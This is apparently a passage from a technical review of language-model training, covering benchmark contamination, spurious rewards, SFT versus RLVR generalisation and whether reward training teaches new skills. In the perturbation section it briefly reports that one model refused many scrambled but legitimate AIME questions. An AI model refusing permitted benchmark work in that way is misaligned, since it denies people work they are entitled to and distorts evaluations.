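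Some of the gain may arise simply because the starting model's score was measured too low. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues wrapped the questions in its official chat format, and 72.2% when they left the format out. This 21.6-point difference is about as large as the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had substantially understated the starting model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one when properly tested.

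Good and bad attempts are equally likely to earn random rewards, so it is still puzzling that these rewards push a model in any direction. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, for example to within 20% of its old value. Once the probability is above the upper limit, rewards no longer raise it, but penalties still lower it. Once it is below the lower limit, penalties no longer lower it, but rewards still raise it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward effect remains and random rewards make likely tokens even more likely.

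The tokens that benefit could belong to a memorised answer or to a useful habit. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing program code, without running it, and that this habit correlates with higher accuracy. Under spurious rewards, its frequency rose from 65% to over 90%. Researchers disagree about whether clipping is strong enough to cause this increase. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rival account in which the bias from clipping is too small to matter and the model's own strength explains the gains.

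In *Mirage or Method?*, a different team (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether contamination is necessary. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tasks that included the Operation part of KOR-Bench, whose problems define new arithmetic operations. Neither model could reproduce the rest of any Operation question exactly, even when shown 80% of it, but both could often solve these questions when given several attempts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Wrong" means the reward favoured incorrect answers.

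| Test | Model | Before | Random reward | Wrong reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 40.8 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 71.0 |
| MATH-500 | Llama | 32.5 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 38.6 |
| Operation | Qwen | 27.2 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 82.4 |
| Operation | Llama | 60.4 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | Qwen | 45.2 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 62.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | Llama | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 49.1 |

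Both models gained from useless rewards on Operation, even though the Llama family is not known for such gains. *Mirage or Method?* attributes this to what the model could already do, as measured by pass@k. That would also explain why random rewards failed on RandomCalculation, where ten-step sums with long decimals were far beyond what Qwen could already do reliably. Training can amplify a partly learned skill as well as a memorised answer. In every row, though, correct rewards did best, and on BBH they were the only ones that helped.

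The most recent evidence also counts against contamination as the only cause. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 at different stages of its development on synthetic grade-school problems. They trained two versions of the model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the switch to more specialised text, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, its own score went from 2.5% to at most 9.5% in 16 runs, while the later version's score went from 13.5% to as much as 80.0%.

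Those maxima overstate the method's benefit, however. The later version's average gain was only 4.5 points, and picking the best of 16 runs by test score still requires the correct answers. A further experiment is harder to dismiss. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, which left nothing to recall. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

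### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Researchers can also change a number in a known question so that the correct answer changes. A model that recites the old answer will then fail. The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, from 2024. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) describes how GSM-Symbolic's developers turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models tended to do worse on the variants, which the developers took as a sign of limits in logical reasoning. In a harder version, adding one clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

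Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, using statistics that allow for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of those 8. With 100 original questions, chance moves a score of 80% by about four points in either direction, so noise could easily have looked like a small drop in the original study. For the same reason, the retest cannot rule out small drops in the other 12 models.

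Stronger models handle altered questions much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 questions. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the text contained distracting material. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which changes the meaning of questions as well as their surface, found the largest drops in performance when it combined its changes with those of earlier benchmarks.

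*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled AIME questions in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems, and explained how to undo each change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely kept their accuracy. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled questions, so its lower score is weak evidence about its reasoning. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

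Typing errors still lower models' scores somewhat. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions without changing the correct answers and recorded the worst result for each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Changes such as typos and stray spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Rephrasing lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

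These last two tests reveal little about recall, because a memorised answer is still right if the correct answer hasn't changed. A model that recognises the question despite the noise can still reproduce that answer. A drop in score shows sensitivity to wording. Memorised answers fail only when the change alters the correct answer, and even then a model can succeed by memorising the template and filling in the new numbers. Moral dilemmas pose the same problem when a new story nearly duplicates a familiar one.

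### When memorisation and generalisation rise together

Evidence of memorisation does not show that a model has learned nothing else. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, studied this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. A program can generate these puzzles, solve them, and replace one statement so that the solution changes. Xie and colleagues measured memorisation by how often a model solves a puzzle but fails after such a small change:

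$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{still solved after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

The consistency ratio (CR) is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its CR is 60/90, or about 0.67.

They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people. The memorisation score (LiMem) reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. Accuracy on unseen puzzles also rose, and training on one number of people generally helped with others. For Llama3-8B, the share of solved training puzzles that the model got wrong after they were changed fell during training, even as LiMem rose. This is possible because LiMem is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, if accuracy went from 40%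 to 95% while the share dropped from 60% to 40%, LiMem would rise from 0.24 to 0.38.

The gains on unseen puzzles were too large to come from guessing. GPT-4o-mini, trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no written steps, solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Random guessing among the 256 possible answers would succeed 0.4% of the time. Training with written steps generally worked even better at that scale. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, perhaps because most of the answers were still partly right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when at most half were.

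The memorisation score depends on how the puzzles are changed. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, the models solved almost none of the puzzles, and the score for Llama3-8B rose to about 0.8. That probably reflects the ordinary associations of the word "knight" more than memory of particular puzzles.

### Which results need caution

Gains on MATH-500, AMC or AIME 2024 call for the most caution when the model is Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, or is built on one of them. Such a gain is good evidence of better reasoning only if it also appears on questions the model cannot have seen and is larger than the gain from suitably prompting the untrained model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends testing a second model family and comparing the results with a run that uses spurious rewards. The comparison run matters for other families too, because spurious rewards also produced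 gains in OLMo-2 and Llama.

AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench are reasonable tests for Qwen2.5, but newer models should be tested on newer questions. Comparing two training methods on the same leaked benchmark doesn't separate generalisation from memorisation, because one method may just be better at drawing out remembered answers. Conversely, small models' accuracy drops on GSM-Symbolic in 2024 are poor evidence about the limits of current models.

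## Learning from examples versus learning from reward

Leaked answers matter less when researchers can change a task's rules between training and testing. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared SFT with RLVR on two such tasks, and its title has become a common shorthand for the difference between the two methods.

In their card game, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In their navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It moves by compass direction ("north", "northeast") in training and by turns ("left", "slightly right") in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

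The table shows the percentage of successes for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under the changed rules. A success is a solved hand in the card results and a correct single move in the navigation results.

| Task | Before | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
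| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT removed nearly all of the model's ability to navigate under the new rule. The gains from RLVR were much smaller, particularly on the card task, where the model still failed 85% of the time. The improvement in navigation matters more than its size suggests, because errors accumulate along a route. If errors were independent, a ten-move route would succeed about 12% of the time at the old per-move accuracy and 43% at the new one.

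The two methods also differed in ways other than the reward. RLVR started from a model that had been through some SFT, which it needed to answer in a stable format. During RLVR, a checking program gave the model feedback on each wrong answer and let it try again. The SFT examples for the card game gave the finished equation without any working, so the experiment provides little evidence about imitating a chain of thought.

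### Obeying the old rule under new instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and examined what the failing models were doing. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 92% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but none when the instructions renamed the four moves as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

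Lin and colleagues then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old rule. Success rose back to 90%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new instruction and wrote "up" and "down" as before. The card game showed the same pattern. Success was 71% under the training rule, 0% when picture cards counted as 5, and 68% when answers to the new prompt were scored by the old rule. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception in the card game, scoring 23% by the new rule and only 1% by the old one.

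The likely cause is that every training example contained the same instructions. Text that never changes can't help predict the answer, so the models learned to depend only on the parts that changed, such as the cards or the position of the boxes. Early in training the models mostly followed the new instructions, but this ability then declined quickly.

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to vary the instructions during training, with random words for the moves and several values for the picture cards. The other was to train on written steps instead of bare answers. The table shows the results for the Llama model, in per cent.

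| Training | Cards: training rule | Picture cards = 5 | Picture cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | Sokoban: ordinary | Moves renamed 1–4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| Bare answers, varied instructions | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 | 91 | 91 | 12 |
| Written steps | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 | 99 | 43 | 24 |
| Written steps, varied instructions | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 | 99 | 95 | 30 |
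| RLVR | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 | 43 | 28 | 2 |

Varied instructions almost completely fixed the problem of renamed moves. But in Lin and colleagues' own results, they raised the score only from 0% to 6% on the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, where picture cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' claim that varied instructions also resolve the failures Chu and colleagues found. When picture cards count as 10 or less in training, the model never practises with a number above 10, so this test changes the arithmetic as well as the rule. Written steps raised the score to 86%, even without varied instructions.

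The comparison with RLVR is less favourable to SFT than the table suggests. SFT imitated written steps from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained with RLVR on the same games. The RLVR run on Sokoban was also a weak baseline, reaching only 43% on the ordinary puzzles. Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each method by its average on these same tests, which inflates every row's scores to some degree. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to handle a changed rule by imitation alone.

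### Matching the amount of training data

In most comparisons, the model also learns from far more text with RLVR than with SFT. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems, and during RLVR the model wrote eight attempts at each one, whereas an ordinary SFT dataset has one solution per problem.

RLVR led to an average score of 43.8 on the twelve general reasoning tests. SFT with one correct solution per problem led to lower averages, 34.9 when a larger model, Qwen3-14B, had written the solutions and 38.7 when the weaker RLVR-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B had written them. Taking 30% of the solutions from the larger model and the rest from the RLVR-trained copy raised the SFT average to 40.1.

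Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT dataset to include, for each problem, as many correct solutions as RLVR had produced in training. With these 39,623 solutions, SFT came close to RLVR. They next added 98,641 wrong attempts to match the total number of rollouts, about 138,000. SFT then averaged 43.7 when the RLVR-trained copy generated all the text and 44.4 when the larger model generated 10% of it.

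This last figure is slightly higher than RLVR's, but the evidence supports a tie between SFT and RLVR. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the gap of 0.6 is about one standard error of the difference if the errors are independent. Hou and colleagues also trained each model only once, and 44.4 is the score of the best of several mixtures. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RLVR scored 42.5.

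Copying wrong attempts may help because most of their intermediate steps are sound. Hou and colleagues had two other models check a sample; one judged the steps right or mostly right in 91% of cases, the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with new correct ones made no real difference (43.4 against 43.7). Repeating text worked less well than adding new text. Three passes over the 39,623 correct solutions took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set, but gave lower general scores.

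The extra solutions seem to help partly by showing the model more methods. Hou and colleagues had a model label the method behind each solution, such as a parity argument or a generating function, and found 138 methods. A dataset with eight attempts per problem covered 132 of them, and one with a single attempt per problem covered 101. A model trained without the solutions that used rare methods gave 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro using such methods, compared with 108 for a model trained with those solutions included.

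They also offer a theory in which each question has K correct methods and the examples mostly use one of them. Every correct method gets the same reward, so RLVR spreads its probability evenly over all K. SFT copies the frequencies in its examples. On a new question that only one method can solve, SFT succeeds almost always if that method made up at least 1/log K of the examples, and at most half the time if it made up 1/K or less.

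The theorem supports SFT less strongly than the experiments do. The methods' shares add up to 1, so at most log K of them can reach 1/log K. For K = 100 that is four, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the other 96, however large the dataset. The even spread under RLVR also depends on an idealised one-layer model trained on the exact average reward. In practice, RLVR samples a few attempts, which may never include a rare method.

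RLVR with GRPO also in effect skips questions that the model never solves, while SFT trains on the solutions to those questions anyway. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested whether this matters in models that take images as input. They sorted training photographs by how many of the model's eight attempts to name the object were correct, then ran SFT on equal numbers of examples from each group. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on photographs it never got right raised its accuracy on familiar images by 7.1 points but lowered its accuracy on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object by 14.1 points. Training it on photographs it sometimes got right raised its accuracy by 7.3 points on familiar images and 1.4 points on artistic renditions. With the hardest examples removed, SFT did better than GRPO on unfamiliar data.

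Hou and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, although reasoning is very different from recognising objects. SFT on about 10,000 problems solved at least once during RLVR gave better general scores than SFT on a larger set that included unsolved problems.

### How much of the gain is answer format

These averages include the suspicious jump on MMLU-Pro, from 9.2 before RLVR to 45.7 after it. Alibaba, which developed the base model, reports that the model scored 45.0 on the same test when the prompt contained five solved examples. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nearly all of the 36.5-point gain came from presenting answers properly.

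The format problem also distorts the comparison with SFT. The table uses the datasets with one solution per problem, and the last row leaves out MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

| Average score | Base model | RLVR | SFT: larger model's solutions | SFT: RLVR-trained copy's solutions | SFT: 30/70 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve tests | 33.8 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| MMLU-Pro alone | 9.2 | 45.7 | 1.1 | 19.4 | 21.3 |
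| The other ten tests | 37.5 | 44.7 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.5 |

A model that scores 1.1 where guessing would score 10 is almost certainly giving answers that the program can't parse. Without these two tests, the gap between RLVR and SFT on the larger model's solutions shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and the mixture scores almost the same as RLVR at one solution per problem. So some of the benefit that Hou and colleagues attribute to larger datasets may come from the model learning to format its answers more reliably.

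RLVR still gains an average of 7.2 points over the base model on the ten tests, but about four fifths of this comes from two of them, BBH and ACPBench. The base model's BBH score of 10.9 also looks suspiciously low. On ACPBench, a set of planning problems, the score rose from 23.3 to 50.1, which could be real transfer. SFT on the RLVR-trained copy's solutions scored even higher there, at 58.0. On the remaining eight tests, RLVR raised the average by only 1.7 points, from 42.6 to 44.3.

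Other researchers have found that format accounts for some, but not all, of the gain from RLVR. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes one study in which reinforcement learning mainly strengthened internal features for formatting, such as those for the markers around an answer. Accuracy rose far more when the grader accepted only the trained format than when it was lenient. Another study held the prompt format constant and found that part of the gain remained.

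RLVR also doesn't always help on unfamiliar tests once format is controlled for. *R³L* (2026), which proposes a rival training method, reports Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K scores in two answer formats. The untrained model scored 73.8% in one and 66.5% in the other. After GRPO on the same collection of competition problems that Hou and colleagues used, its scores fell to 57.6% and 47.4%. Reward training on harder mathematics damaged performance on grade-school mathematics, and the choice of format can't explain the drop, which occurred in both.

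### Why reward training preserves other abilities

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had compiled to study transfer from mathematics to other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RLVR.

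To see what had changed inside the models, Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature is a recurring pattern of activity. For each one, they measured how far it belonged to the trained model rather than the base model:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert w_{\text{trained}}\rVert_1}$$

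Here w is the weight vector the crosscoder uses to rebuild each model's activity from the feature. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means only the trained model uses it. Most features were near 0.5 under both methods. But SFT produced many with a share above 0.8 and some with a share near 0, meaning the trained model had largely stopped using them. RLVR produced few of either. The new features appeared early in SFT and stayed, while the most distinctive features under RLVR kept changing until late in training.

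Shi and colleagues then looked for features that cause the better performance. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RLVR-trained model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five general tests. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching them off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of these questions. Forcing them on in the base models led them to correctly answer 12.5% to 56% of questions they had previously got wrong.

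Chance could produce much of the second result. If a model has answered a four-option question wrongly and then chooses again at random, it will be right 25% of the time. On PIQA, a two-option test that wasn't used to select the features, forcing the features on corrected 28% and 33% of the errors, less than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Forcing on the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is just disruption. The features may also be related to format, since Shi and colleagues looked for them at the last token of each sample and kept only those common to every test. Qwen3-4B's starting score on CommonsenseQA was 20.1%, about what guessing among five options would give.

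The evidence that SFT and RLVR had different effects is stronger than the evidence that the algorithms themselves caused the difference. Both methods used the same problems, but SFT trained the model to imitate solutions written by Qwen3-32B, while RLVR trained it on its own attempts. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times higher. Either difference could have caused the SFT model to gain many new features and lose old ones.

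### What the algorithm itself contributes

Copying another model's writing should do more damage than training on a model's own attempts, because SFT makes larger changes for tokens to which the model gives low probability. For each token in an example, SFT pushes up the model's raw score for that token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. The push is 0.1 for a token with p = 0.9 and 0.99 for one with p = 0.01. Another model's phrasing contains many improbable tokens, so copying it causes large changes that have nothing to do with getting the answer right. A model's own attempts consist mostly of tokens to which it already gives high probability.

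If this is correct, SFT should work better when its examples resemble the model's own writing. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) tested this by shifting expert solutions towards the base model's style before training on them. Across science, mathematics and open-ended tasks, this could generalise better and forget less than both ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, note that training on a model's own rewarded attempts works even when the developer rarely collects new ones.

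Staying close to the base model helps but isn't enough by itself. When Lin and colleagues added penalties that kept the SFT model near its starting point, it handled changed instructions better than a model trained with plain SFT on answers, but not as well as one trained on varied instructions. A short training run may also make SFT look worse than it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance on other subjects can fall at first and recover later. With enough training, long written solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like Chu and colleagues' card game, improved performance in many other areas. Weaker models mostly learned to write longer answers, and training on poor-quality solutions hurt performance.

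Hou and colleagues' averages give a rough estimate of how much each factor contributes. At the full data size, using solutions written by the RLVR-trained copy rather than by the larger model adds 7.0 points. Using the full set of the copy's solutions rather than one per problem adds 5.0. Running RLVR instead of SFT on that full set adds 0.1. Answer format inflates the first two numbers by an unknown amount, but the reward algorithm shows little sign of any benefit beyond the text it generates.

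RLVR still makes a substantial contribution by generating that text. The text is in the model's own style, uses several methods and leaves out problems that are far too hard, and nobody has to design a dataset. Hou and colleagues' best SFT data and Lin and colleagues' written steps both came from models already trained with RLVR. RLVR doesn't vary the tasks or instructions, so the developer has to do that under either method. In the Sokoban experiment, the result was 0% without that variety and 91% with it.

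## Whether reinforcement learning adds new skills

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, so it can only reward solutions that the model has already written. Some researchers conclude that RLVR makes a base model's rare successes frequent and does little else. Others argue that small rewarded improvements add up to solutions that the base model would practically never have produced. If the first group is right, anyone who can check answers automatically could get the same solutions by sampling the base model many times, and RLVR wouldn't help solve unfamiliar problems that the base model can't already solve.

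### When the base model gets many attempts

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for the first view by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They made the same comparison for models that write code and for a model that answers mathematical questions about images.

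The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. At 128 attempts on the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained copy. The base models had no solved examples in their prompts and often gave badly formatted answers, so the comparison didn't favour them.

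The curves can cross because pass@k is an average over problems. In a hypothetical two-problem test, for example, training makes the model nearly certain to solve the easier problem but less likely than before to solve the harder one.

| | Success per attempt, easier problem | Success per attempt, harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
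| Trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but it almost never solves the harder problem. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with a rate of zero. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered only two problems.

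Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. A copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model, however many attempts both had. Those solutions could contain methods that the smaller model would never have tried on its own.

### Objections to the crossing

Lucky answers may affect how many attempts a base model needs to overtake the trained model in mathematics, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the base model also overtook on programming problems, where a lucky guess would have to pass a full set of tests. Besides the grade-school problems described earlier, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for AIME 2024 problems with success rates below 5%. They found at least one sound chain for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained model. That is a small sample, and there is other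 evidence that luck matters on hard problems. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that small models often reached correct answers to their most stubborn problems through incoherent or wrong steps.

Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In Yue and colleagues' run, however, more training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Raising the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, and they left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a project called ProRL, in which prolonged training extended what a model could solve on puzzles that its base model handled badly. The choice of task may therefore matter as much as the length of training.

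RLVR also makes a model's attempts more alike, so repeated sampling helps less. Yue and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the trained model choose its words more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but remained lower than the base model's.

The most serious objection, made by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, is that the base models could already solve most of the benchmark problems given enough attempts, so they had little need to learn anything new in training. A fair test needs problems that the base model fails to solve even after many attempts.

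### From no solutions to all of them

Sun, Cao and colleagues built such a test, a collection of programming puzzles called DELTA. Some of the puzzles adapt Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape and the player builds a factory to sort them. The model must describe its factory in a programming language the team invented, so its pretraining data can't have contained any solutions in that language. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

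The instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B solved none of the HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Plain GRPO couldn't improve it, because GRPO gets no training signal from a question when every attempt fails.

The team got round this problem by training in two stages. In the first, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. A program that passes six tests out of ten gets a higher reward than one that passes four, so GRPO can learn from the difference even when both programs are wrong. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still extremely rare, possibly because crude programs get a lot of partial credit. For example, a factory that accepts every tape passes every test in which the tape should be accepted.

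In the second stage, only programs that passed all the tests earned a reward. The success rate was no longer zero, but it stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, so the training would have seemed not to work if it had been stopped after 300. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all, so a success rate of 0.5% would give about four correct programs to learn from. Performance then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved 100% of the test puzzles.

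This result is hard to describe as making an existing success more frequent. If the original model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its success rate was probably below 0.023%, or about one in 4,300, though it may not have been zero. Partial credit also gave the model more information than a check of the final answer would, so the experiment doesn't show that plain RLVR could have done the same. The test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles, so they were new instances rather than a new kind of task.

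Transfer to other families was inconsistent. Sun, Cao and colleagues tried replacing the partial credit with practice on easier families. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but practice on an equally difficult family, which treats the colours as the digits of a binary number, did not. On a harder family called PREPEND, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero even with partial credit.

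Sun, Cao and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six separate features, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. But it stayed near zero on problems that required a different insight, for example that a ball with a special starting position repeats the same path forever. On the OMEGA mathematics benchmark, Sun and colleagues found that models often scored above 69% on separate skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that combining skills is harder in mathematics because a problem may require a new plan, whereas a programmer can combine two simulations by merging their code.

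### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan and colleagues controlled what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew before reward training. They taught it 25 functions that transform strings, for instance by removing repeated letters or putting a mark around each character. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16. The model first wrote solutions with the definitions in view, then trained on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant.

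The team then split the functions into two sets. They used RLVR to train the model on pairs from one set only, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on functions from the other set, nested up to six deep. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions, and from about 1% to 15% on four. When RLVR used only single functions, accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper nesting.

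The gain still shrank quickly with depth. The model trained on pairs solved 64% of new pairs but 27% of triples. If each function had an independent and constant chance of error, the model would have solved 51% of triples.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model by SFT on its own correct solutions to the same pairs. It reached only 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on triples. The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning is far wider here than in Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where SFT on enough attempts matched RLVR. However, imitation can sometimes teach combination. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a similar study with strings, SFT on worked combinations alone raised accuracy on four nested functions to 40–48%.

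On problems with one or two functions, the model without reward training caught up when given more attempts, matching the pattern Yue and colleagues found. With five functions, however, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Before reward training, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to problems with three nested functions, often by analysing only one of the functions. Afterwards it no longer did this, and most of its failures came from getting a single function wrong.

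Some of this ability carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that could do the game's basic arithmetic steps scored about 17% on problems with three numbers. After reward training on nested strings but not on Countdown, it scored 35%. A model with the same string training but no preparation for Countdown failed completely.

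Both sides of the dispute are partly right about this experiment. The model could already solve most pairs given enough attempts, and RLVR made it solve them more reliably. Because it had learned to work through the nesting more consistently, it could then solve deeper problems that it had almost never solved before.

### When a final answer can teach a combination

Other teams have struggled to reproduce this result. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned the separate skills gained nothing from RLVR on problems with three to five parts unless earlier SFT had included some two-part examples. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, accuracy on four nested functions stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning, but rose to between 50% and 61% when reinforcement learning started from the model trained on worked combinations.

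In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers an explanation and tests it on three small models. The task used two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. SFT taught the models to perform each operation almost perfectly on its own, and some were also trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. All then received the same reward training on mixed sequences. The table gives the success rate with one attempt, in per cent.

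| Mixed examples before RLVR | Qwen3-1.7B: before → after | Gemma-3-1B: before → after | Qwen2.5-1.5B: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Knowing both operations wasn't enough. Gemma improved without mixed examples. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, although it had solved none of the test problems. Those few successes may explain the improvement, because they gave the reward something to reinforce. The same factor probably explains why the teams disagree. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs that their model sometimes got right, while the unsuccessful runs began with longer problems that the models hardly ever solved.

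A success must also depend on taking the right steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study an idealised model that has a fixed list of skills and chooses one at each step. For each skill at each step they define the task-advantage ratio

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill used at this step})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill not used at this step})}$$

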